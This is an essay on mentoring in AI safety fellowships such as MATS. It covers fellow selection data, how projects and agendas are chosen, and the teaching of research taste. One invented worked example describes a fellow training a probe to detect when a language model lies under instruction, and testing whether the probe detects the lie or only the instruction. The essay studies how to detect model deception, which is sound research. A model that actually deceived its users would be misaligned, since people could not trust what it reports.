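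*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 14 studies of programmers' productivity and found no statistically significant difference by experience, though 14 studies may be too few to detect one. A survey of practitioners, *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), comes closer to the employers' view. Senior staff were the most likely to report the largest time savings, but also the most likely to report none. These are people's own estimates, and the open-source developers' estimates of their own productivity were badly wrong.

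The experimental results and the employers' views may both be right, because they concern different things. Most of the experiments measured how fast people finished tasks or how many they finished, using tools from 2025 or earlier. The employers were talking about agents that write whole features, and about the problems bad code causes for whoever has to maintain it. Most of the trials would count a junior who finishes more tasks but leaves a mess behind as a success. The employers' concern seems more relevant to alignment research, since a fast experiment that tests the wrong thing is of little use. But that concern is an impression from interviews, and nobody has tested it on research.

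Even if the employers are right, who gains most from today's tools has only a modest effect on the decision to mentor. How long a newcomer stays useful matters far more. Suppose AI doubles a senior researcher's output and raises a junior's by half. The junior's year is then worth about 0.19 of a senior year instead of 0.25, and the threshold in the example rises from 2.4 to 3.2 points. Cutting the newcomer's useful career from three years to six months, without that change in output, raises the threshold from 2.4 to 14.4 points.

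Automation also changes what is worth teaching. AI companies expect it to take over most routine experiments, so according to MATS they increasingly look for people with "extreme research taste", meaning judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. A mentor who mainly teaches fellows to run experiments is teaching a skill that is losing value, while judgment should become more valuable for as long as people have better judgment than AI.

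AI tools do not yet seem to replace the teaching itself. Maier and colleagues also pooled ten studies of programming students and found no reliable gain in exam results from learning with AI. The students were mostly at school or university, so the result is weak evidence about research training.

### How mentors choose fellows

Mentors' time is scarce, and this affects how programs select applicants. In 2024 Rocket and colleagues wrote that MATS would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because mentor time was its limiting constraint. That is reasonable for the program, but it makes a rejection weak evidence against the applicant.

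Some programs let mentors choose their mentees from the start. Pivotal, a nine-week research fellowship in London, used to select fellows and then match them with mentors. In 2025 it switched to a "mentor-first" model, in which people apply to one or more named mentors. The aim was for projects to be well scoped from the beginning and led by people who know which contributions would be useful. MATS also treats mentors as the best judges of who can contribute to their projects.

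Mentor-first selection makes an applicant's chances depend heavily on which mentors they apply to. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors' acceptance rates ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes interviews with twelve mentors, five of whom made an offer. Applicants with few contacts in the field may not know which mentors would suit them.

MATS now screens applicants with central tests before mentors choose among them. Applicants for the cohort starting in January 2027 first answered written questions about their background and took a 20-minute reasoning test. Those in the empirical track then took standardized tests of research taste and coding, and those who passed applied to particular streams. Mentors ranked their applicants, often after interviews and further work tests, and the final match used rankings from both mentors and applicants.

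Work tests ask applicants to do a small piece of the job. Neel Nanda leads research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, at Google DeepMind and is one of MATS's longest-serving mentors. He asked applicants for the 2023–24 cohort to spend about ten hours, and at most sixteen, on a small open problem in the field. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* describes his ideal application as one that teaches him something new, states a hypothesis, gives the evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. Another mentor asked applicants what they could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone. Such tests are close to real research, but they favor people who can spare a weekend or more without pay.

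Mentors learn more about candidates from trial periods, but trials take more effort. Nanda selects from a larger group through a training phase that ends in a short research sprint. MATS's main phase also serves as a trial for the extension phase. After the winter 2023–24 program, 50 of the 63 fellows applied for an extension, and MATS accepted 36 based on mentors' endorsements, grades for a written research plan, and whether they had won outside funding.

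### What MATS's selection data show

The only detailed evidence on how well these methods work is a set of 31 analyses of MATS's records, dated 10 May 2026. The set is unsigned, and MATS does not appear to acknowledge it publicly. It is probably genuine, because it draws on data that only MATS would normally hold and its description of the application stages closely resembles MATS's published one. The summer 2026 applicant and offer numbers given earlier also come from it.

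The main measure is the mentor evaluation, in which mentors score fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the program's mission. Cohort 9 in the table is the one before summer 2026.

| | Cohort 6 | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well coding scores predict admission (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | – | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of coding scores with mentor evaluations | – | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
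| Variance in mentor evaluations explained by application features | – | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| Variance in mentor evaluations explained by one general factor | 62% | 60% | 66% | 69% |

Applicants who scored high on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test, were much more likely to be admitted, but fellows' scores did not predict what mentors thought of their work. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* calls this pattern robust and recommends against using the test as a score in selection. That goes further than the data allow, because mentors evaluated only the people who were admitted. If reviewers admit weak coders only when the rest of their application is outstanding, the weak coders in the program will have other strengths that make up for their coding. The test can then look useless among fellows even if it predicts performance well among all applicants. MATS still gives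 applicants to its empirical track a coding test, though perhaps a different one.

Other parts of the application did little better. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education and background with, in cohorts 8 and 9, reviewers' ratings of things like publication record and research independence. These explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variance in mentor evaluations. (Its text sums this up as less than 25 percent, which two of its own three figures contradict.)

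Even these figures are probably too high, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data. The description of the analysis suggests that it used five predictors for cohort 7 and nine for each of the other two. With that many predictors, random numbers would on average explain about 9 percent of the variance in cohort 7, and 14 and 17 percent in the others. The cohort 7 result is therefore no better than chance, and the other two are real but modest.

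Tests designed to resemble research have not clearly solved the problem. For summer 2026, 393 applicants took a test of research taste in which they assessed a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* found that mentors ranked 47 percent of applicants with the top grade and 12 percent of those with the bottom grade. The test predicted mentors' choices about as well as MATS's overall application score did, and the two scores were almost unrelated, so together they may work better than either alone. But mentors may have seen the grades, and their choices don't show whether they later found the applicants' work good. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no correlation between the application score and a five-hour engineering test set by Anthropic and OpenAI. All 87 people who took that test had already passed several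 rounds of selection, which again makes a weak correlation likely.

References have a similar record. In cohort 9, mentors rated fellows with a referee from an AI safety organization 7.65 out of 10 on average, and the rest 7.31. Among the 59 fellows with full data, *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that having such a referee did not improve on predictions of mentors' ratings from reviewers' scores alone. The study looked only at where referees worked, not at what they wrote, so it doesn't show that references are useless.

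Poor prediction may also be partly due to how fellows' performance is measured. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one general factor accounts for 60 to 69 percent of the variance in mentors' scores. If the four qualities were unrelated, it would account for only about a quarter. The paper attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of someone influences every separate score. That is plausible, but good fellows may also really be good at most things, and the scores alone are not enough to separate the two explanations. Having several people rate the same fellow independently would help. A second factor accounts for another 21 to 23 percent of the variance in every cohort, so the scores are not quite one-dimensional.

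Mentor evaluations also agree poorly with the program's other measure of fellows' work. In *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, the correlation between mentors' scores and reviewers' grades for fellows' research plans fell from 0.23 in cohort 7 to 0.06 in cohort 9. The reviewers' grades did not predict publications either. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* shows that the average mentor evaluation has stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 since cohort 6, despite changes in how MATS selects fellows. The changes may have made no difference, or mentors may judge fellows against others in the same cohort, in which case the average would hardly change even if fellows improved.

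*Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that publication record was the most consistent predictor of both mentor evaluations and later publications. It is also the measure most likely to favor people who have already had a good mentor. The data suggest that mentors can use applications to rule out clearly unsuited applicants, but should not put much weight on small differences among the rest.

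### A standard form for mentors' testimonials

Employers would like to use mentors' judgments in hiring. Several of the employers MATS interviewed found ordinary academic references nearly worthless, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted mentors whose standards they know to write a standardized testimonial for every fellow who finishes a program, covering research taste, speed of execution, communication and independence.

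If mentors fill in this form the way they fill in MATS's evaluations, employers will get four scores that mostly repeat one overall impression. That would still be useful, since an honest impression from someone who has watched a fellow work for three months is more than most employers have now. Employers would learn more if the form asked for specifics, such as a decision the fellow made without help, or how the fellow compares with others the mentor has supervised.

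Testimonials would also make a mentor's evaluation matter more to fellows. Rocket and colleagues noted that some fellows already hesitate to tell mentors about their problems, because the evaluation affects whether they can continue in the program. If employers also read it, fellows would have even more reason to keep quiet about a project that is going badly.

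## Choosing the project and the research agenda

A project in a cohort program lasts a few months, but it usually places the fellow within a research agenda, and people often stay with an agenda for years. Fellows partly choose their project and agenda when they decide which mentors to apply to. How much they can still decide after that depends on the mentor.

### Who picks the project

SPAR mentors define their projects before anyone applies. The program listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one from Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley on detecting harmful intent in a model's internal activity and stopping the model before it acts. Anthropic sets the subject more broadly, and its fellows work on some of the company's highest-priority safety questions. Assigned projects suit short programs because the mentor can check beforehand that the question matters and can be answered in the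 time available. Anthropic reports that over 65 percent of its more than 200 fellows have published work from the fellowship, though fellows chosen so selectively would probably publish often regardless of who chose the questions.

The risk is that the fellow carries out the plan without understanding the reasons for it. This shows when an experiment gives an unexpected result and the fellow waits for the next meeting to find out what to do. One fellow in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort realized too late that a mentor "wanted just to code and not ask or think about the high level".

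Other mentors offer a list of projects. In the same cohort, a team of mentors from New York University let fellows choose a project at the start or propose one that matched the mentors' interests. A list gives the fellow some choice, and the mentors have already ruled out hopeless ideas. But a fellow who has only short descriptions may pick whatever sounds most impressive, then lose interest once the routine work begins. Mentors may also care much less about some projects on the list than others, and give only brief, general comments on them. Spending only two or three days on each of two projects before deciding would expose both problems.

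Rocket and colleagues report that the most common arrangement in that cohort was for mentors to shape the fellow's research. MATS still says that fellows develop research directions together with their mentors. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025), who applied to several of last winter's programs, explains that people either propose a project when they apply to a MATS mentor or settle it with the mentor after acceptance. When mentors shape the research, fellows get to practice choosing a question while someone experienced keeps them from wasting months. One fellow credited a mentor's advice on research directions with preventing "waaaaay less valuable research".

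When a mentor helps shape a fellow's project, the process can fail slowly. The mentor may improve the idea at every meeting until it is the mentor's own and the fellow cannot name a decision he or she made. Or the two may keep adjusting the question as the program runs out of time. MATS required each fellow to submit a research plan halfway through, which set out the danger the research addressed, how the work would reduce it, and the steps of a project. This requirement forces a decision, but five weeks into a ten-week program is late to make one.

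Some mentors let participants choose their own project. GovAI's *DC Fall Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2026) describes fellows at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, carrying out a project "of their choice". Neel Nanda's MATS applicants also choose their own problem, within interpretability. *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* describes a recent round in which about 32 applicants were to enter a five-week training phase ending in a sprint. The eight or so with the best sprint projects would then spend 12 weeks writing papers in pairs, and each pair would get 1.5 hours of check-ins a week, so most people who cannot find a good question drop out before the main program.

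Without such a filter, beginners struggle to choose their own project. A fellow in the winter 2023–24 cohort complained that the direction was "left quite open ended and I was mostly on my own". Another enjoyed the intellectual freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved, and got enough guidance only with help from another fellow and program staff. It is a warning sign when a fellow brings a new idea to every meeting but has not yet run an experiment on any of them. For most people in a 12-week program, a project that the mentor assigns or shapes is a safer start, and the extension phase leaves time for a more open one.

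### Choosing mentors means choosing topics

MATS picks its mentors first and lets them pick fellows, so its choice of mentors largely determines what fellows study. For winter 2023–24, its executives judged prospective mentors on how much their agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, whether it could open up a new paradigm, and how experienced the mentors were. The executives also considered what each mentor would do without MATS and how supporting them would affect the wider field. They wanted a "diverse portfolio of research bets" so that the program would still be useful if some agendas failed.

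The process became more formal the next year. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people applied to mentor for winter 2024–25 and asked for 223 fellows in total. MATS expected to take 80 fellows and eventually took 77. Twelve advisors from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants, mostly in their own areas of expertise. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to correct for the advisors' biases.

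An average rating favors agendas that nobody dislikes. If four advisors all give an applicant 7, the applicant gets in. If two give 10 and two give 3, the average is 6.5, and the applicant gets in only if MATS wants the variety, even though half the advisors think the work is outstanding. Unusual agendas are more likely to divide opinion like this. A commenter also said that MATS should have named its advisors instead of describing them only in aggregate, so that outsiders could judge whose views shape the program.

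MATS worried about steering the field even in 2023–24, when it had about 60 fellows and the field had about 500 technical researchers. It is probably smaller relative to the field now. But the combined yearly intake of all fellowships is comparable to the whole research workforce, so their organizers' combined choices matter far more than MATS's choices did then.

Interpretability featured in 52 percent of the final presentations from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. In the discussion under the retrospective, Nanda put the share of fellows doing interpretability at 44 percent. The figures may differ because some fellows in other areas used interpretability methods. MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share, and for winter 2024–25 it accepted a smaller proportion of the mentor applicants who worked on interpretability than of those who worked on evaluations, oversight and control. Interpretability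 still had a larger share of the fellows than of the mentors.

A commenter who works in AI policy argued that the fellows' interests resulted from how MATS chose mentors and fellows, and that it should take many more people in governance. Ryan Kidd replied that MATS could not find the mentors. It had approached seven governance researchers for summer 2023, and only one was interested. A second attempt, for winter 2023–24, had little success. For summer 2024 and winter 2024–25, it approached 25 and asked them to tell others, which brought in seven more expressions of interest. A program can change its mix, as the commenter said, but it may have to recruit mentors for a year or more before the change reaches fellows. MATS has kept widening its range, and its *Autumn 2026* announces the program's first biosecurity track.

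Public project lists let readers track topics across programs. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, December 2026) collects the projects and mentor streams listed by MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, and labels each by theme. Garg, who had applied to many such positions, regards every project as a bet by the field on what its next researchers should learn. Counts of listings show what mentors offer, which may differ from what fellows end up doing. They also give a part-time SPAR project the same weight as a full-time MATS stream, since each appears as one entry.

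### Two lineages

Interpretability is one of the areas of alignment research where it is easiest to trace how ideas passed from senior researchers to newer ones. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Neel Nanda helped write *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), which set out a way to reverse-engineer small language models. Nanda assigned it, along with two later papers from Olah's team, to the trainees he mentored in late 2023, who included Joseph Bloom. According to MATS, Bloom wrote SAE Lens, software for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. Bloom has since mentored juniors at LASR Labs, a London program, and now heads a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

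Another line of research began in Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. As a doctoral student there, Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with Russell and two other professors. The paper models a robot that must help a person achieve a goal only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell went on to lead a group at MIT, where Stephen Casper became his doctoral student. In 2023 the two co-wrote a survey with other researchers on what can go wrong when developers train models on people's ratings, and that winter Casper mentored MATS fellows. The methods changed a great deal, but the researchers still worried that a machine would learn the wrong goal from people.

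Co-authorship shows that people worked together, but not who influenced whom. Nanda's mentees had usually chosen interpretability before he accepted them, since his application consists of an interpretability problem. Kidd made a similar point about MATS as a whole, saying that fellows seem to want to continue with their agendas but had to want to work on them to get in. In a testimonial, Bloom credits MATS with skills and a network, which is compatible with already having been interested in the topic. A mentee who changed topics while working with a mentor, or took up a method that only the mentor's circle was using, would be better evidence of influence.

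A mentor's change of mind can also help show whether former mentees' research agendas are their own. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and seven colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems whose solution would directly help advanced AI go well, and judges progress by experiment. If Nanda's former mentees elsewhere make the same change without new evidence of their own, he still influences their choice of agenda. Those who keep to the older agenda probably held it as their own already or have come to do so.

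### Should juniors inherit an agenda?

An existing agenda gives junior researchers working tools, examples to copy and colleagues who can spot mistakes quickly. Nanda, who says his job at Google DeepMind biases him, thinks alignment teams at the leading companies are better places for early-career researchers to learn technical skills, partly because more talented people work there. He is skeptical of inexperienced people who start organizations. The opposing worry is that the field may miss the right approach to alignment if junior researchers all copy their mentors, since nobody knows which approach will work.

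A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose an existing agenda has a 20 percent chance of being sound, and that if it is, each researcher on it has an independent 10 percent chance of making the decisive discovery. A newcomer makes a difference only if the *n* people already there all fail, so joining them raises the chance of success by

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ.

If a new agenda has only a 2 percent chance of being sound, a lone researcher working on it has a 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 chance of making the discovery. That is better than joining the old agenda once it has 22 researchers. But if a junior working alone, without tools or colleagues, has a 1 percent rather than 10 percent chance of making the discovery on a sound agenda, joining the old agenda is better until it has 44 researchers. The case for new agendas therefore depends on how well juniors can work without an established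 group.

In 2022, Adam Shimi started Refine, a three-month paid program modeled on startup incubators, at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* explains that participants would get help finding their own research directions instead of working on ones the field already trusted. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science, and received feedback on their ideas but had no individual mentors.

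Refine aimed to produce radically different research agendas, but Shimi (2022), in *What I Learned Running Refine*, judged that none of the five participants had one. Two were pursuing their own ideas, which were close to established ones, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help build the field, and one felt unready to work on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts, and all would highly recommend the program. Conjecture judged Refine more useful for building the field than for research.

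Shimi blamed the program's design. He had advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, so he was never going to attract linguists or sociologists. He had not selected strongly enough for people who could generate ideas, learn from mistakes and cope with the difficulties of independent work. He also wished he had started by teaching participants the state of the field and having them look for holes in existing models of alignment. The last point suggests that even people who want to leave the established agendas need to know them well first.

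Five people are too few to show that the idea cannot work. Even if each had a one-in-five chance of producing a new agenda, which would be excellent, a cohort of five would produce none about a third of the time. Three months is also very little time to develop an agenda. But Shimi came to doubt the goal itself, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to someone else. He ran no second cohort and went back to working on that question.

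Newer programs have approached the problem differently. *AFFINE a retrospective* describes a 2026 retreat where participants taught one another and looked for new ways to frame the deepest difficulties of alignment. The MATS Residency looks for people who already have an agenda. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) reports that the residency pays up to 30 researchers a year between $155,000 and $285,000 to pursue their own long-term work for 6 to 24 months, with experienced advisors. Recruiting people who already have an agenda avoids Refine's hardest task, but does little for juniors who don't have one yet.

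### When to leave the mentor's topic

Studies of other sciences link later success to gradual independence from a mentor, so most mentees who stay in research will have to decide whether to leave their mentor's topic. A mentee can start by imagining that the mentor drops the topic tomorrow, as Nanda's team did with much of its earlier program. A mentee who would carry on, and could explain why to a skeptical researcher, has no pressing reason to leave. If they couldn't explain it, they have been relying on the mentor's judgment and should learn the mentor's reasons before rejecting them.

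The next step is a two-week trial of the new project. The mentee writes down a question that the mentor's approach cannot answer, a first experiment, and a result that would justify giving up. Afterwards the mentee shows the work to the mentor and to a researcher with no stake in either topic. It makes sense to switch if the trial has produced a specific next step and at least one of the two thinks the question deserves several months. If the mentee wants to switch mainly because the current project is going badly, they should stay with it, because the new one will probably go badly at some point too.

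In a 12-week program, the trial should come near the end, because mentees who change topics in week eight usually finish neither project. Mentees who will need a reference should tell the mentor about the trial before they start it.

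## Passing on research judgment through joint work and feedback

A mentee who can design a two-week trial of a new topic, and tell from the result whether to continue, already has a good deal of research taste. Chris Olah distinguishes taste from technique, such as training models and programming well. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he says taste is probably harder to develop.

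### Why reading is not enough

The best-known study of what scientists fail to learn from texts is *The TEA Set*, by the sociologist Harry Collins (1974). In 1970 a Canadian defense laboratory announced a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other physicists tried to copy it. Collins interviewed people at the seven British laboratories he found that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. Even then, many first attempts failed and led to more visits and calls.

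In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gives an example of what people missed. The wire between a heavy capacitor and the top electrode had to be short, because the inductance of a long wire slows the surge of current too much. A circuit diagram shows the connection but not its length. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor near the electrode, while those with only the diagram naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and their lasers did not work.

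Some of what the articles left out could have been written down. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always includes enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to do it. In 2021 Collins remembered the published information as very good, but in 1974 he had reported that the early articles were inadequate and that some scientists thought them misleading. The 1974 account is probably more reliable. It shows that scientists got the missing information through personal contact, but not how much of it better articles could have provided.

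A later case involves a skill that was harder to describe. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that their sapphire crystals kept vibrating far longer than anyone in the West could measure. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow team that finally repeated the measurement in 1999, after a week in Moscow and two visits from a Moscow physicist. During the second visit, the physicist and the team spent 90 hours together in the laboratory in one week.

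Collins credits the chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea of tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Collins lists several kinds that pass between scientists in person. In one kind, which he calls mismatched salience and which is common in mentoring, the expert and the newcomer pay attention to different details, so the expert does not realize what needs explaining and the newcomer does not know what to ask. Watching each other work solves this. Visitors also unknowingly pick up important habits that the experts themselves are unaware of.

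Alignment researchers work mostly in software, and a newcomer can copy code exactly, so fewer experiments should fail because of small physical details such as the length of a wire. But the code for a finished experiment does not show which ideas the researcher rejected earlier, or why one odd result seemed worth a week's work.

Nobel laureates describe learning this kind of judgment from their teachers. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 laureates then living in the United States for *Scientific Elite*. They valued the standards of work and way of thinking they had learned more than the facts and techniques. But she interviewed only winners, and equally well-taught people who never won might have said the same. A commenter on *Teaching the Unteachable*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, points out that a laureate's students also get strong recommendations, the best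 equipment and freedom from teaching duties. The interviews are therefore good evidence that people notice themselves learning judgment, but weaker evidence that this judgment led to their success.

### What research taste consists of

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Olah uses "taste" to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems. In his 2025 post series *My Research Process*, Neel Nanda defines it more broadly as whatever guides a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious right answer. The broader definition is more useful to a mentor, because a fellow may choose a project only once in a program but makes smaller decisions of this kind every week. At least five parts of taste can be practiced separately.

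Choosing a question means asking what anyone would do differently once they had the answer. This applies to the whole project and to each smaller question within it.

Predicting results means that researchers write down what they expect an experiment to show before running it, preferably with a probability. A wrong prediction reveals a mistaken picture of how the model or the method works. Nanda thinks good intuition about interpretability experiments depends on a detailed picture of both, including what each standard technique can and cannot show.

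To design an experiment that separates two hypotheses, a researcher has to find a case where they predict different results. Nanda recognizes a bad design when he can easily think of other explanations for its results.

Doubting a good result is hard because people rarely notice when they aren't doing it. In his post on truth-seeking, Nanda writes that too little skepticism "just feels like doing research." Fellows should therefore look for a baseline and a rival explanation for every good result, even when they feel no doubt.

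People who have grown attached to an idea find it hard to stop working on it. Olah suggests that researchers take a week or two every year or two to list the most promising directions and ask which one they would choose if they were starting from scratch. A fellow with only 12 weeks needs a quicker method, such as deciding before each experiment what result would end that line of work. Nanda observes that people usually become confident in their ideas long before the ideas are good. He often mentors people who are too attached to flawed ideas, and finds that seeing a few of those ideas fail helps them a lot.

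### Why judgment about big decisions develops slowly

Researchers improve their judgment by predicting a result, seeing what happens and working out why they were wrong. They can do this daily for small decisions. Ethan Perez, who supervises alignment projects at Anthropic and in outside programs, recommends in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) that experiments run often should take no more than about 16 hours. A fellow can then start one in the evening, read the result in the morning and plan the next during the day.

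A fellow who runs five experiments a week gets 60 results in 12 weeks. Suppose one fellow predicts 70 percent of results correctly and another only 50 percent. After 60 predictions each, the better one will be ahead more than 98 percent of the time. Now suppose they also choose projects, with 70 percent of one fellow's projects succeeding and 50 percent of the other's, and each finishes three a year. After a year, the better one will have had more successes only 54 percent of the time. Three outcomes a year are also too few to show a researcher whether their own choices have improved, and each outcome depends partly on luck and on how well they carried out the work.

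A mentor's opinion can partly replace these missing results. In Olah's first exercise, the junior researcher writes a list of ideas, a mentor rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss the ones they still disagree about after some thought. An hour on 30 ideas gives the junior researcher more feedback than several years of finished projects. Olah acknowledges that this feedback is less reliable than trying the ideas, and it can only be as good as the mentor's taste.

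Another of his exercises avoids this problem. When someone else publishes an idea that the junior researcher once had, the junior researcher compares the results with what they had expected. Being beaten to publication can be unpleasant, but it provides feedback from an actual experiment that the junior researcher didn't have to run. A fellow who writes down 50 ideas with predicted results during a program can keep checking them for years.

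### From watching to working alone

Watching the mentor work is a good way to start. It helps most when the mentor goes through new results unrehearsed, saying aloud what seems odd and what to ignore. The fellow should note anything the mentor does without explaining it, and ask about it afterwards. Nanda's training for MATS applicants has included research walkthroughs and critiques of papers. According to Rocket and colleagues, one trainee said the training had made them more confident in their intuitions and also more skeptical. Olah suggests asking researchers how they pick problems, and suspects that doctoral students would learn more from this than from pitching their own project to every visitor.

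In pair research, the mentor and fellow work on the same experiment and take turns at the keyboard. While the fellow types, the mentor sees mistakes that the fellow would never have thought to report. The Glasgow team's leader told Collins that the visitor from Moscow would warn that a change would make the measurement worse, "and, right enough, you would change it and it would get worse". With an expert beside them, the team got both the prediction and the correction within minutes. But pairing takes so much time that a mentor with only two or three hours a week for each fellow would use them all in one afternoon, so a more experienced teammate may have to do most of it. Perez expects full-time researchers on his projects to meet another collaborator at least once a week, in addition to the group meeting.

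A fellow can practice by predicting the mentor's answers, which takes almost none of the mentor's time. Before asking whether to run experiment A or B, the fellow writes down what they expect the mentor to say and why. If the prediction is wrong, Nanda advises finding out what the mentor knew or considered that the fellow did not. He strongly recommends restating the mentor's reasoning in one's own words and asking what is missing, and calls this one of his most effective ways of learning from people. The reason matters more than the answer, because a fellow can learn that a mentor always asks for more data without learning when more data would help.

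Written critique works best when the fellow has already taken a position. Perez asks juniors to post an update after each full day's work, covering what they did, what comes next and what is slowing them down. He also wants them to bring plots and a ranked list of next steps to meetings, because they know the project better than he does and he finds it easier to rank a list than to come up with one. A comment such as "Drop the third experiment, because both explanations predict the same result" gives the fellow a rule to use again, unlike "looks good". For any commitment of more than a month, Preetum Nakkiran, a researcher quoted by Olah, recommends writing a few pages on why the question is interesting, why the answer will be valuable and what the result is likely to be. Fellows can use language models to critique these drafts between meetings.

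A post-mortem compares what happened with what the fellow had written down beforehand. Fellows who have kept a log can't persuade themselves afterwards that they expected the result. Nanda asks whether the result came from luck, execution or judgment. If a bug ruined the experiment, the failure is only weak evidence against the idea. Successes deserve the same attention, because fellows can learn bad habits from lucky ones.

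Finally, the mentor gradually withdraws help. In his rough criteria for a strong collaborator, Perez gives 70 percent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly and 20 percent to driving the project's direction. For beginners he puts even more weight on execution, since he often sets the direction himself. He wants collaborators eventually to propose better next steps than he would, so that he mostly approves them. He thinks most people can get good or better at most of his criteria in 6 to 18 months. A 12-week program lasts less than half of even six months, so mentors should not expect to hand over every decision. They can let the fellow decide first which experiment to run next, then when to stop, and last which question to study.

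### One weekly meeting

The following meeting and its numbers are invented. A fellow wants to detect when a language model is lying, and has trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations to tell honest answers from dishonest ones. The fellow got the dishonest answers by adding instructions to mislead the user, worded in many different ways. On 200 transcripts not used in training, half of them dishonest, the probe is right 94 percent of the time. The fellow proposes spending the next three weeks repeating the work on four larger models.

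The mentor first asks what objection the fellow expects. The fellow says 200 transcripts may be too few. But the margin of error is only about 3 percentage points and guessing would score 50 percent, so the result is not luck. The mentor then asks how well a classifier would do if it used only the words in the prompt. The fellow guesses 65 percent. They run this baseline in ten minutes, and it scores 91 percent.

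The probe was therefore right on 188 transcripts and the baseline on 182. They disagreed on 14, and the probe was right on 10 of those. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 18 percent of the time.

The mentor then suggests that the probe may be detecting an instruction to lie rather than the lie itself. In the fellow's data, every lie came with such an instruction and no honest answer did, so both explanations predict the same result. Repeating the work on larger models would not distinguish them. The mentor asks the fellow to find cases that would, and together they draw a table of what the probe should do in each case under each explanation.

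| | Prompt asks for a lie | Prompt does not ask for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Model lies | Both explanations: flag | If it detects lying: flag. If it detects the instruction: no flag |
| Model tells the truth | If it detects lying: no flag. If it detects the instruction: flag | Both explanations: no flag |

The fellow remembers throwing away 60 transcripts in which the model ignored the instruction to lie and told the truth. Running the probe on them will take an hour. Getting the model to lie without telling it to, for example by having it play a salesperson with a sales target, will take two days.

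Perez recommends Jacob Steinhardt's principle of reducing uncertainty "at the fastest possible rate". It comes from a 2018 essay in the course readings of MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT. By that principle, the one-hour test comes first and the larger models last. The fellow thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the probe detects lying, and the mentor thinks 30 percent. Even by the fellow's estimate, the test has a 30 percent chance of saving three weeks (15 working days), so it saves 4.5 days on average. They agree to postpone the larger models if the probe flags more than half of the 60 honest answers.

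The next day the probe flags 51. The fellow concludes that it detects the instruction, but the mentor replies that a model that considers lying and then tells the truth might have similar activations. So the fellow runs the second test, with 100 lies and 100 honest answers from the sales role-play. The probe flags 21 of the lies and 18 of the honest answers, so it barely separates them when no instruction is present. The fellow now plans to build a dataset in which every prompt asks for a lie and the model complies about half the time. The baseline should then get little help from the words in the prompt. If a new probe clearly beats it, the larger models will be worth three weeks.

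The immediate fix is a baseline and a better dataset. The fellow should also notice the more general mistake of asking whether 94 percent could be luck without asking what else could produce it. In the research log, the fellow might turn this into a rule to list every difference between two groups before training anything to tell them apart. The mentor will know the fellow has learned this if, a month later, the fellow brings a different kind of result and has already tested a rival explanation. A fellow who adds a word-counting baseline to every experiment, even those without text, has learned what this mentor asks for without understanding the reason for it.

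### How much taste fellows gain

The main published figure comes from MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort. Rocket and colleagues asked fellows to rate their own research taste out of ten at the start and end of the program, and the average rating rose by 1.35 points. A 5 meant that fellows could tell when they were stuck but not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant that they could usually find and pursue good directions alone, so the average gain was slightly less than half the distance between the two. Fellows reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53 points) and knowledge of the field (1.93).

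These ratings are weak evidence. There was no comparison group, and many fellows would have learned something from ten weeks of research elsewhere. People who spend ten weeks on a program also want to believe that it helped. But the ratings could also understate what fellows learned, because learning what good judgment looks like may make someone rate their own lower. Rocket and colleagues suggest this as one reason some fellows' ratings of their skills and knowledge fell.

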